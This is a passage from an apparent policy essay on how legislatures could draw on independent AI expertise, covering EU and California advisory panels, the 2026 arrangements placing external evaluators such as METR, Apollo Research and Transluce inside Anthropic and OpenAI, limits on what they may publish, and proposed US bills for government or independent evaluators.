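The EU panel has the most useful powers. Its members must be independent of AI developers. If they suspect that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal alert and ask the Commission to demand information from the company. They cannot make the demand themselves, so the Commission could block an inquiry it found inconvenient.

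California's group had the clearest effect on a law. Governor Newsom set it up after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. In June 2025 it published a report recommending more transparency, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of dangerous incidents. Senator Scott Wiener expanded his existing bill to reflect the report, and Newsom signed it that September. The group succeeded partly because it reported to the governor, who could veto the bill. But one of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, also ran an AI start-up, so experts chosen by a governor can still have a financial interest in the advice they give.

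None of these bodies works for a legislature in the way OTA did, and a committee can't order a study from any of them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before release. Those tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

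Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or commercial rivals. Evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic started with METR. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The table shows three of the agreements.

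| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Redactions of confidential information, and conditions on using conversations with employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

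Altman had also promised "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objected that evaluators could not read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on requests for more access.

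*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which let Apollo publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An employee who wants to warn the public therefore still needs another protected route.

Funding is a further problem. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but Anthropic said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

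### What a legislature could learn from them

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to say when its findings depended on redacted evidence, and listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Legislators can therefore read METR's conclusions and see where evidence is missing, but can't judge whether the conclusions are sound.

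Even so, evaluators can catch things that no hearing would. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, and still treated a true figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The gap is small, but it would matter if a law set a limit at a factor of two. A senator who asked Anthropic's chief executive about the public statement would have had no reason to suspect the gap existed.

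Committees could therefore question evaluators as well as executives. They could ask which conclusions depend on redacted evidence, what access the company refused, and whether its public statements match its internal ones. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and legislators could ask to read the same version in a closed session. Congress could also subpoena that version, since a private confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse a witness from complying. But companies give evaluators access voluntarily, and might offer less if they expected every report to reach Congress.

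Reading the full report wouldn't settle everything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make standard safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement, and the legislature has to trust their judgement instead of the company's. A committee could ask companies to commit in advance to specific claims, such as how many serious incidents their monitoring will miss in a year, and ask the evaluators to check them.

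Congress is considering making some of this compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations. Government evaluators would not depend on a company's goodwill or money, but they would work for the executive branch. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that staff at the Commerce Department's existing AI safety centre now informally report to the White House, which has raised concerns about their independence.

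Congress created OTA partly because of a similar worry about relying on the executive branch's experts. A law could address this by requiring evaluators to send their full reports to the department and to both parties' leaders on the relevant committees at the same time.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in that time.
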